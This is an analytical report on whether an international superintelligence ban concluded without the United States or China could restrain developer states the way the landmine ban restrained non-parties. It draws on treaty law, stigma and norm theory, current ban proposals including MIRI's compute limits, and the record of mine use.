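# Would a superintelligence ban signed without the United States or China work as the landmine ban did?

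## The treaties, the proposed ban and the question

A superintelligence ban would be an international treaty against building artificial intelligence that exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. No such system exists yet, but several leading AI companies say they aim to build one. Since late 2025, a growing number of scientists, legislators and campaigners have urged governments to forbid it. The companies closest to the goal are American and Chinese, so the United States and China would be the natural first parties to a ban, but neither has agreed to one.

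In 1997 a group of mostly small and middle-sized states, led by Canada, concluded a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, although the United States, Russia and China would not join. They hoped that shared condemnation would stigmatize the weapon enough to restrain even the armies of states that had not signed. A ban on superintelligence by states that do not build advanced AI would rest on much the same hope. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the landmine ban and its successors relied on, and on whether the same conditions exist for AI.

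### Whom a treaty binds

Negotiators settle the text of a treaty and adopt it, and governments then sign. Where the treaty requires ratification, as most important ones do, signing does not yet commit a state to its terms. According to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, signing authenticates the text and expresses a willingness to continue the treaty-making process. It also creates a duty to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state commits itself to the terms by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in parliament, or by acceding to it, the equivalent act for a state that did not sign in time. The gap between signing and ratifying can last for decades. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it.

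A treaty enters into force when it becomes legally binding on the states that have accepted it. Each treaty sets its own condition for this, usually a number of ratifications. The landmine treaty required ratification by any forty states.

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) codifies the general rules for treaties. It defines a *party* as a state that has accepted a treaty's obligations and for which the treaty is in force. Every other state is a "third State", or non-party. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third State without its consent, and under Article 35 that state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. Custom, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and believe they must do, has separate requirements.

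If none of the states that join a superintelligence ban builds advanced AI, the treaty would prohibit something none of them was doing. Nearly all of its effect would have to come from its influence on states that had not joined.

### Four precedents

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Britain, France, Germany and Japan joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they were leaving.

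The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions does the same for weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area, many of which do not explode until somebody picks them up. Norway led the negotiations. The membership is similar to that of the landmine treaty. Britain, France, Germany and Japan have joined, while the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not.

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its parties to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It entered into force in 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member.

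The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community were in it from the start, China and India joined in the early 1990s, and every UN member state is now a party. To keep it from taking effect without the major consumers of these chemicals, the drafters required ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption in 1986.

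The mine, cluster munition and nuclear treaties are non-great-power treaties, concluded without, or against, the most powerful states in the field. They also belong to *humanitarian disarmament*, the practice of banning a weapon because of what it does to people, with smaller states and campaign groups in the lead. The Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *From Landmines to Algorithms* (2026) traces the mine ban to a deadlock in the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva, where any member could block a decision. In October 1996 Canada started a separate series of meetings, the Ottawa Process, which continued in Vienna, Brussels and Oslo the following year. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, pressed governments to act. Human Rights Watch's *Alternative Processes for Negotiating a Killer Robots Treaty* (2022)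 recommended the same approach for autonomous weapons, after years of talks in another consensus forum had failed to produce even voluntary commitments.

Many of the states that joined the mine ban had mines in their own arsenals, so the treaty could have an effect even if no state outside it changed its behavior. The parties to the nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons to give up. The membership of a superintelligence ban without the United States and China would look more like that of the nuclear treaty, though the ban's supporters would rather compare it to the landmine treaty.

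### What the ban would forbid, and to whom

*Superintelligence* means AI that would exceed human ability in nearly all kinds of mental work, including research and strategy, rather than only in narrow tasks such as chess or protein folding. The exact wording varies a little between proposals. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general AI systems that exist at a given time. People already use these systems, and which ones count changes as better ones appear. The proposed ban is on superintelligence, which companies are working toward by building frontier AI.

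A *developer state* is a state whose companies or agencies build frontier AI. In late 2026 the main ones are the United States, home of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and China, home of DeepSeek and several rivals. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate that private AI investment in 2025 was nearly $286 billion in the United States, against a reported $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out much of what the state directs. Five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

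Some countries besides the United States and China also have companies that build general AI models. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, though neither builds the leading models, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The British or French government would therefore give something up by signing a ban, but its signature would not stop the projects nearest to superintelligence.

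### The call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a one-sentence open letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and until the public is strongly in favour. By July 2026 the letter had 71,390 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists among the first signatories the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates and describes the group as the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

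The sentence does not specify which states would join a treaty, how it would be enforced or who would judge when the two conditions hold. The ban it calls for could end, unlike those in some later proposals. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that the bill Senator Bernie Sanders presented in the United States in September 2026 would make the prohibition permanent and set up a cabinet department to police the industry. In Britain, more than seventy members of the two houses of Parliament asked the prime minister to back a ban bill by the MP Alex Sobel, and the government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

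Governments acting together have so far asked for less than a ban. On 21 September 2026, leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an effort led by Finland and Norway. They want mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and talks on an international institution that could set standards and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council took part. Aguirre (2026) noted in *Statement* that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week. In November, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) alongside companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its central promise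 is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. These texts show that non-developer states will act on frontier AI without Washington or Beijing. They are weak evidence that the same states would sign a ban, and companies racing to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to co-sign one.

### Who would have to join first

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would begin with the United States and China. Each would have a veto on an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and other countries would join afterwards. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*,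 accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its council had ten seats for elected states and five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include the United States and China.

The draft has to turn "superintelligence" into something that an inspector could check. Its formal definition is an AI so far beyond human cognition that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and nobody could safely test for that. So the drafters limit the computing that goes into training, the process in which a model's internal settings adjust to data. They count in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs:

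- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is forbidden.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it needs approval and monitoring.
- Further training of a model that already exists may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.
- Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must stand in a monitored facility.

The chip limit reinforces the training limit. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so the largest cluster that could escape monitoring would need two years at full theoretical speed to reach 10^24 operations, and longer in practice.

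These limits sit well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, mentions an estimate that some thirty models had passed 10^25 by 2025. People could go on using existing models, but companies could not train new ones of that size. A fixed limit also loosens over time, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After three years, a training run at the limit would achieve what once took 27 times as much computing, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient training. Although superintelligence is still hypothetical, this version of the ban would immediately stop the main business of the leading AI companies.

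Scher and colleagues begin with the United States and China because, they argue, if only cautious actors stop, the others will carry on. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Outsiders would therefore lose access to AI chips, and could face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on their facilities. They concede that the political will does not exist yet. MIRI suggests building it in small steps, starting with the two governments tracking their own hardware and promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure.

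Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, asks Britain to prohibit the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states for a global ban. He makes this proposal in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, which the defence think tank RUSI published in June 2026. He thinks Britain is well placed to lead because it held the first AI safety summit in 2023 and set up the first state institute for testing AI models. He argues that states share an interest in a ban because none of them gains from a technology that nobody can control. He does not explain what the coalition should do about a state that disagrees.

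In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that the United States should prohibit superintelligence at home and negotiate a treaty with other countries under a "trust but verify" regime. Members would respond to any outsider's attempt to build superintelligence with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. He grants that there is little appetite in Washington for international cooperation, but points out that people said the same about nuclear non-proliferation.

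Other proposals would have the middle powers, influential states that are not superpowers, begin alone. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* describes an agreement with trade penalties for outsiders that would take effect once its members accounted for a fifth of the world's economic output and a fifth of its population. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes that France, Britain, the European Union or any other willing state start by forming a coalition with open membership, which would announce in advance what conduct it would try to deter.

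The idea of starting without the developer states already has advocates. None of these plans relies on condemnation alone. The two middle-power schemes add penalties or deterrence, Miotti adds sanctions and an American lead, and MIRI adds inspectors and the threat of force. A ban on the landmine model would have to work without most of these measures.

### The argument under test

A *norm* is a shared standard of what a proper actor does, whether or not it is law. *Stigma* is a mark of disgrace attached to an activity, so that doing it costs an actor standing. A stigma-based treaty is one that its makers expect to change outsiders' behaviour by making an activity disgraceful, and not by inspection or force. With those terms, the case for a superintelligence ban without the developer states runs as follows:

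1. Bans that states concluded without the most powerful countries changed the conduct of countries that stayed outside.
2. They did so through stigma.
3. The conditions that made this possible also hold for superintelligence.
4. Therefore a ban on superintelligence by states that do not build frontier AI would change the conduct of the states that do.

People can reject this argument at different steps. The historical claim may be true of mines but false of nuclear weapons, in which case it matters a great deal which of them superintelligence resembles. Countries outside the treaties may also have changed their behavior for reasons that had little to do with disgrace. An army that has found a better weapon, for example, can give up the old one and say it did so on principle. Someone who accepts all of the history may still doubt that it applies to superintelligence, because mines were cheap,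 familiar and of limited use to a great power, and a system that outperforms every human researcher would be none of those things. Most of the disagreement is probably about this last doubt.

Even if the argument is sound, the ban might achieve less than its supporters need. If countries outside the landmine treaty lay 90% fewer mines, far fewer people lose their legs, so partial success is worthwhile. But MIRI's drafters hold that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. On that view, a treaty that persuaded every developer but one would have failed. People who expect superintelligence to arrive gradually, or to be less deadly, can put more value on a treaty that only slows development.

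The conclusion could also be true even if the argument fails. Non-developer states might change what the developers do by withholding something the developers need, without relying on stigma. A treaty based on this more ordinary leverage would need different members and clauses from the landmine ban.

"Change the conduct" covers three hopes. The first is that officials, engineers and the public in the developer states come to share a norm that decent countries and companies do not build superintelligence. The second is that banks, pension funds and other backers refuse to finance it. The third, and most ambitious, is that the United States and China eventually join the treaty.

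These changes in norms, investment and signatures can each occur without the others, and they need not come in that order. Most people in a country may think a project is wrong while their government funds it for security reasons. Investors may pull out because they fear lawsuits or poor returns, even if nobody's moral views have changed, and a company with large revenues or a state sponsor may not need their money. A government may sign for appearances and never ratify. A ban by outsiders may also help push Washington and Beijing into a bilateral deal of the kind MIRI has drafted, in which case the ban would achieve its purpose without either of them joining it.

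## How stigma is supposed to change the behaviour of states that do not sign

The argument for a ban without the developer states depends on the claim that stigma changed how non-signatories behaved in the earlier cases. Campaigners often use "stigma" to mean any bad publicity, but a causal claim needs a narrower definition, because governments also change their behaviour to avoid embargoes, lawsuits or expense.

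### What stigma is, and what it is not

The sociologist Erving Goffman developed the modern idea of stigma in the 1960s to describe how people shun those they regard as deviant. Adler-Nissen (2014) applies this idea to states in *Stigma Management in International Relations*. She uses Bruce Link and Jo Phelan's definition of stigmatization, which has four components. People pick out and label a difference, they link the label to undesirable traits, they separate "us" from "them", and those labelled lose status and suffer discrimination.

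Goffman wrote about stigma attached to persons, whereas disarmament campaigners attach it to a weapon and hope it will spread to whoever uses that weapon. In their sense, an activity carries stigma if an audience that a government cares about would treat it as a lesser kind of state for engaging in that activity. The audience therefore matters as much as the act. If seventy governments condemn a weapon and Washington doesn't care what any of them think, the condemnation does Washington no harm.

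Several related ideas are easy to confuse with stigma:

- A *norm* is a standard, and stigma is one possible penalty for falling short of it. The United Nations has asked rich countries since 1970 to give 0.7% of their national income in aid. Most miss the target every year, and nobody treats them as outcasts.
- A *taboo* is stronger. Officials who face a stigma may weigh the disgrace against the benefit and go ahead, but under a taboo they do not consider the act at all. Williams (2026), in *On Theories of Change*, quotes Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, on Russia's nuclear threats. Such talk was once "quite taboo", he said in 2025, but people now discuss tactical nuclear weapons as if their use could be contained. A government that used one would probably still be disgraced, even though the taboo has weakened.
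- A *legal duty* binds a state whether or not anybody thinks less of it for a breach, and a state without the duty can still be disgraced. Russia and Ukraine never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and both have reportedly used the weapon since 2022. Neither broke that treaty, so if it cost them any standing, it did so through stigma.
- A *sanction* is a penalty that governments impose on purpose, usually through money or trade. The United States has kept up an embargo on Cuba for more than sixty years. It has done economic damage, but the Cuban government has made its pariah status a source of pride.
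- *Reputation*, in the ordinary sense, is what others expect of a state given its record. The Corruption Perceptions Index ranks countries by how corrupt they seem, and a bad score can affect how much aid a country gets. Adler-Nissen does not count this as full stigma. Donors may regard a country as a bad risk and still treat its government as an equal.

Cuba also shows that a state can choose how to respond to condemnation. Adler-Nissen calls its response *counter-stigmatization*, in which the accused state takes pride in the label and tries to make its accusers look like the wrongdoers. Her example of *stigma recognition* is West Germany, which accepted the world's judgement on Nazism and slowly regained its standing by cooperating with its neighbours. She uses Austria to illustrate *stigma rejection*, in which a state accepts the standard but denies that it has fallen short.

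She expects the choice to depend on whether the state shares the norm and how powerful the state is, and very powerful states may feel able to ignore shaming. This is discouraging for a superintelligence ban. An American administration could say that it also opposes uncontrollable AI and that American companies are building safe AI. A Chinese government could describe the ban as a scheme to keep China behind. Neither government would have to stop any of its country's AI work, and both arguments would probably be popular at home.

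### From testimony to treaty

Supporters of the nuclear ban have explained in some detail how they expect stigma to work. Williams, who directs the nuclear programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reconstructs their reasoning and calls it the "delegitimization" theory of change. A *theory of change* is an account of how a group expects its actions to lead to its goal, which here is nuclear disarmament. The supporters took their method from the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions. Williams is a critic, and she wrote the paper for a centre at Lawrence Livermore, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Her history relies largely on interviews with American officials, but she bases her account of the theory on its advocates' own writings.

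The process starts with what she calls "ideational reframing", in which people stop discussing a weapon in terms of deterrence or its use in battle and start discussing what it does to human beings. Governments held three conferences to discuss nuclear weapons in this way, in Oslo in 2013 and in Nayarit and Vienna in 2014. At Nayarit, a Hiroshima survivor said that the day after the bombing his father saw the bodies of schoolgirls who had jumped into the river to escape the fire. Others presented data on cancer near the Nevada test site. The hope is that people who hear this will find it harder to accept "stability" as a sufficient justification for the weapons.

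Some ways of framing an issue work much better than others. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) give the example of female genital mutilation. Its opponents made little headway while people called it "female circumcision", which made it sound like the accepted male practice. They also report, from Sikkink's earlier work with Margaret Keck, that norms spread most easily across cultures when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to injury is short. A mine that blows off a child's leg fits that description, but the case against superintelligence depends on a much longer chain of reasoning.

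Then states write the condemnation into law. Beatrice Fihn, who led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, called this a way to "codify the stigma". Finnemore and Sikkink give the more practical reasons that a treaty settles what counts as a violation and gives governments procedures for coordinating their disapproval. A treaty is not strictly necessary, since votes for women spread around the world before any treaty required them.

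Once a treaty exists, its members try to influence one another and governments that are still hesitating. Finnemore and Sikkink call this socialization, and they suggest three reasons why it works. Leaders want to look legitimate, partly because their own citizens judge them by what other countries say. They want to belong. They also want to think well of themselves and to have others think well of them.

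Public criticism of governments that are slow to join may matter less at this stage than one would expect. In *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, Petrova (2019) studied how the mine and cluster munition treaties came about and concluded that praise and the wish to be seen as a leader drove the early growth in support. Petrova's related conference paper, *Status-Seeking and Non-Hegemonic Normative Development*, focuses particularly on African and Latin American governments. Campaigners offered them a leading role and pointed to American obstruction as a contrast that would make them look good.

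### From members to outsiders

The political scientist Adam Bower offers the fullest account of how a treaty could also put pressure on states that have not joined and are unlikely to do so soon. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2015), he argues that a treaty is part of a wider social system of legal and non-legal elements, which puts pressure on members and non-members alike. The general law of war already requires every army to distinguish civilians from soldiers, and forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The preamble of the mine treaty invokes both principles, and the United States, Russia and China accept them too. Critics can therefore say that mines violate rules these states already accept, and point to the treaty as evidence that most of the world agrees, without having to argue that it binds states that rejected it.

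Suppose that an army outside the treaty wants to go on using mines. Its government will probably meet the pressure in several places:

1. *Public justification.* Journalists and other governments ask why it needs a weapon that most countries have given up, and a spokesman has to find an answer. In the 1990s American officials kept explaining why they needed mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take this as evidence of a norm, because otherwise there would have been nothing to explain.
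2. *Rhetorical entrapment.* This is pressure on a state to act on principles it has endorsed in public. The United States had at first supported the idea of banning mines, so critics could quote its own words back at it. Petrova has used the concept to explain how Britain went from obstructing the cluster munition ban to championing it.
3. *The legislature.* Members of parliament who already dislike the weapon can cite the treaty as proof that theirs is the normal view abroad. They can then attach conditions to budgets or forbid exports.
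4. *Procurement.* Officers who must choose between two systems have a reason to avoid the one that may cause a scandal or become impossible to export. Manufacturers can make the same calculation. Nobody in this process needs to feel any shame.
5. *Allies.* The mine treaty forbids its members to assist anyone in doing what it prohibits. An army that lays mines may find that its partners refuse to transport them or to plan operations around them.

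After enough of this, supporters hope, the prohibition will become part of customary law.

Stigma would in many ways work differently for AI than for landmines. The United States and China have accepted no older treaty that treats building a powerful AI system as wrong in itself, so a superintelligence ban would have less existing law to build on. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Critics could quote it, but either government could reply that it is managing the danger. Procurement rules affect AI companies only to the extent that they depend on government contracts, and most of their customers are private.

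Bower's 2017 book suggests another reason for caution. It compares the mine treaty with the statute of the International Criminal Court, which also went ahead without the great powers. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, he found that both treaties affected non-parties, but that the effects were clearly weaker for the court. The court makes deeper demands on a state's sovereignty and depends more on the resources of powerful states, so they can obstruct it more easily. A superintelligence ban looks closer to the court on both counts. It would ask developer states to give up a central industrial and military project, and nobody could verify compliance without their cooperation.

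### The tipping point and the states that matter

Supporters of a ban signed without the United States or China often hope that once enough countries join, the rest will find it awkward to stay out. This hope usually rests on Finnemore and Sikkink's model of the norm "life cycle", which has three stages. In *emergence*, committed people called norm entrepreneurs persuade a first group of governments. In the *cascade*, other governments follow quickly, many without any pressure at home. In *internalization*, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Many norms never get past the first stage.

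Studies rarely find a tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink count more than eighty years between the first women's rights convention, at Seneca Falls in 1848, and 1930, when twenty states, about a third of the total, had given women the vote. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Support for a landmine ban grew much faster. About sixty governments, again roughly a third, supported a ban by May 1997, and 122 signed the treaty that December.

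The one-third threshold is an observation from a few cases. Finnemore and Sikkink call their hypotheses tentative and say that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict it. The nuclear ban has passed the threshold by headcount, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. More than seventy countries have joined the treaty, and a third of the UN's 193 members is about 64.

The model's second condition, which is quoted less often, is that some of the states adopting the norm must be *critical states*, those without which the norm's aim cannot be fully achieved. A country that neither made nor used mines was not critical to the mine ban. France and Britain both produced them, and Finnemore and Sikkink think that their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped set off the cascade. A state can also be critical because of its moral stature, as South Africa was under Nelson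 Mandela. Not every critical state has to agree, since the mine norm cascaded even though the United States refused to sign.

This exception is much less helpful for superintelligence. The mine ban could work without a critical state or two, because partial success still spared people. If a single holdout is enough to defeat a superintelligence ban, as MIRI's drafters believe, every state able to build superintelligence is critical, and all of them have to agree. A treaty among non-developers would begin with none of the leading developers, and it could pass any numerical threshold for membership while still lacking the states it needs.

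The absence of the United States or China would also weaken the social pressure. In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, a norm cascades because enough states, including enough critical ones, have redefined how a respectable state behaves, or at least how a liberal or European one does. When France gave up landmines, other armies could see that a serious military power had decided to manage without them. If a hundred countries without frontier AI renounced superintelligence, the United States and China would learn only that countries unable to build it would prefer that nobody build it.

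Petrova argues that the mine and cluster munition norms spread partly because the great powers opposed them, since opposition gave smaller states a chance to lead. American and Chinese hostility might attract members to a superintelligence ban in the same way. But her argument is about why states join, and a treaty that gains members by casting the United States as the villain may not make the United States more likely to listen. It may even harden opinion there.

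Williams similarly argues that the nuclear ban's theory of change relies on three questionable assumptions: that legal instruments drive disarmament, that campaigners and non-nuclear states can influence nuclear-armed states, and that if some nuclear-armed states gave up their arsenals, others would follow. The last worries her most, because public campaigns put more pressure on democracies than on autocracies.

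She contrasts the theory with the nuclear powers' "step-by-step" approach, in which rivals first improve relations and then negotiate verified cuts. She credits this approach with most of the roughly 90% fall in the world's nuclear forces. By that reasoning, the best hope for a superintelligence treaty is a bargain between Washington and Beijing when their relations improve. She concedes that the approach offers no clear way to eliminate nuclear weapons, and that it tends to treat governments as if they could only wait for better times.

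Stigma can also drive away the states whose cooperation a ban needs. The United States, Britain, India and Pakistan each took part in at least one of the three humanitarian conferences. The campaign then turned towards a ban, and Williams agrees with Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, two scholars of nuclear policy, that this wasted a chance for practical work on nuclear risks. Supporters of the treaty reply that the nuclear states had boycotted the process all along, but Williams disputes this. A superintelligence ban could likewise make American or Chinese officials less willing to discuss testing or incident reports with its members.

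### Would they have done it anyway?

Some political scientists doubt that treaties change much even among their members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually keep their treaty commitments, but argue that this is weak evidence of the treaties' effect because states often write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. A landlocked country, for example, could comply with a ban on submarines without changing its behaviour. In their view, agreements that require real sacrifice tend to need enforcement.

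von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, puts the problem in statistical form. Her example is Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund, under which a state promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. An earlier study by Beth Simmons had found that states which accepted the obligation generally honoured it. But governments do not join at random. The ones that accept may already have open economies and intend to keep them open, for reasons that a researcher cannot observe. When von Stein adjusted for this, she found that the legal promise itself had little power to constrain. It mostly *screened*, separating states that were going to behave that way from states that were not.

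Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them, so evidence that it screens them does not count against its constraining them. They also objected that von Stein's method relied on strong statistical assumptions, and that selection explained little of the gap between her results and Simmons's. Their first point seems right, since a person who joins a gym is keener on exercise than average and may still exercise more because of the membership.

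This exchange concerns states that join. Perfect compliance with a superintelligence ban by states without frontier AI would therefore prove very little.

States that never joined a ban had no reasons for joining that could explain what they did later, but they may still have had reasons other than the ban to change. Campaigners may also pick weapons that armies were already losing interest in, and a ban on such a weapon will look like a success even if it has no effect.

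Bower replies that the proper test is whether a state has done something it would not otherwise have chosen. By this test, the number of signatures matters little, and a non-party that changes course against its own preference is better evidence than any number of compliant members. He argues that the landmine ban passes this test, even for major military powers such as the United States. Nobody can observe what a government would otherwise have chosen, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour that the two views explain differently.

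| What a state outside the treaty does | If stigma is at work | If it is only suiting itself |
|---|---|---|
| Conceals the activity | It fears disgrace if others find out | It keeps uncontroversial military projects just as secret |
| Offers excuses | It accepts that the activity needs justifying | Excuses are cheap, and its conduct stays the same |
| Halts production or use | It stops while the activity is still useful | It stops what it had already planned to retire |
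| Gives up the banned item but keeps a similar lawful one | The ban explains the difference | The two items differed in usefulness |
| Carries on openly, even proudly | The stigma has failed or backfired | It never expected to lose anything |
| Resumes when a threat grows | The stigma was real, but too weak for the new situation | It had held back only because it felt safe |

A state's excuses for keeping a weapon are weak evidence, on their own, that stigma has changed its behaviour. Finnemore and Sikkink separate the existence of a norm from any change in behaviour, so an American official who explains why mines are necessary in Korea confirms that the norm exists without showing that it has changed what the United States does. Restraint that sacrifices a military advantage is much stronger evidence, especially if it begins after the treaty and officials argued against it at the time. Comparing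 similar weapons also helps. If an army gave up anti-personnel mines but kept anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, the treaty would be an obvious candidate explanation.

Concealment would be a bigger problem for a superintelligence ban than for the landmine ban. An army that hides its mines will probably lay fewer of them, so secrecy can be a sign that stigma is reducing the harm. A government that hid a superintelligence project out of shame would also show that the stigma was real, but the project could be just as dangerous and would be harder for outsiders to monitor.

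## What the mine, cluster munition and nuclear bans did to states outside them

The three humanitarian bans cover weapons of very different military value. An anti-personnel mine wounds whoever steps on it and slows an advance. A cluster munition can hit a whole artillery position or a column of trucks at once. Governments that own nuclear weapons believe these protect them from invasion. If stigma restrains states outside a ban no matter how much they want the weapon, all three bans should have had some effect on them. If it restrains them only from using weapons they can do without, the effect should be smaller for cluster munitions than for mines, and smallest for nuclear weapons.

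The record looks more like the second pattern. It has worsened for all three weapons since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so earlier studies, including Bower's, now look too optimistic.

### Mines: trade, production and use

Bower counts about fifty countries that had once produced anti-personnel mines and 34 that had exported them. When he wrote, nobody had confirmed any transfer of mines between states after 1997. Fifteen governments used mines in 1998, but later only about two a year did.

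Much of that improvement came from countries that joined the treaty, but some outsiders changed too. Egypt, Israel and Nepal ended production without joining, and Israel, Pakistan, Singapore and South Korea banned or suspended exports. The end of the open trade is Bower's best evidence about outsiders, because Russia, China and the United States had all been exporters. The trade was also easy to give up, since a simple mine could sell for as little as three dollars and exporters lost a customer with each country that joined the treaty.

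Some of the change began before the treaty. The US Congress stopped landmine exports in October 1992, five years before the treaty, when the International Campaign to Ban Landmines was just forming. Early campaigners may deserve some credit, since they had allies in the Senate.

States outside the landmine ban that felt threatened kept using mines even in the five years after it was signed in Ottawa, when publicity against mines was at its height. After gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, India and Pakistan massed troops on their border and laid mines along it, in one of the largest such operations in decades. Russia also used mines in Chechnya during those five years.

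More recent figures are worse. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey, describes extensive use by Russia and Myanmar, neither of which has joined the ban, and Human Rights Watch (2025) adds Iran. That is only slightly more governments than in the good years Bower describes, but the number of governments doesn't show how heavily mines are used. Russia has mined long stretches of a front that runs for about a thousand kilometres, and other armies noticed that its minefields did much to stop the Ukrainian counter-offensive of 2023.

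Mines and other unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than the year before, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity Mines Advisory Group. About 84% of them were civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that this is the highest total since 2020 and attributes it partly to new use, production and acquisition. But casualties are a poor measure of how governments outside the bans behave, because the count includes victims of old minefields and of devices that armed groups build themselves.

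### Thirty years of American policy

The United States is the outsider that supporters of the mine ban cite most often, and it is the most useful comparison for a superintelligence ban. Bower's manuscript mistakenly describes it as having signed the treaty. According to Landmine Monitor, the last signatory to ratify was the Marshall Islands, in March 2025, and the United States has never ratified, so it cannot have been a signatory. It therefore had no duty even to respect the treaty's purpose, and any restraint it showed was voluntary.

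Successive presidents have changed that choice many times:

| Year | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | George H. W. Bush | Congress suspends exports for a year, and later renews the ban |
| 1996 | Clinton | The military gives up mines that do not self-destruct, except in Korea |
| 1998 | Clinton | The United States aims to join the treaty by 2006 if it can find alternatives |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | It drops that aim and keeps self-destructing mines for use anywhere |
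| 2014 | Obama | It promises no use outside the Korean Peninsula, and no new production |
| 2020 | Trump | It again permits self-destructing mines anywhere |
| 2022 | Biden | It returns to the Korea-only rule |
| 2024 | Biden | It makes an exception in order to supply Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | It again permits self-destructing mines anywhere |

American conduct changed much less than American policy. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* dates the last American deployment of anti-personnel mines to 1991, in Iraq and Kuwait, apart from a single mine in Afghanistan in 2002. Production ended in 1997. Campaigners estimated that the military had about 90,000 anti-personnel mines ready in the region before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but it laid none of them.

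Supporters of the treaty can reasonably cite this as restraint by a superpower that had mines and no legal duty to avoid using them. But it is hard to tell how much the United States gave up. In Afghanistan and Iraq, American troops were usually advancing or patrolling among civilians, and their own minefields would have got in their way.

Decisions that somebody in the military resisted are better evidence. One concerned the Army's Spider, a defensive munition that a soldier sets off by remote control. The original design had an optional mode in which the victim would trigger it, which would have made it a mine under the treaty. Members of Congress objected, and the Army ended up without that mode. This is close to the legislative pressure that Bower's theory predicts, though the Army lost only one feature and still got its weapon.

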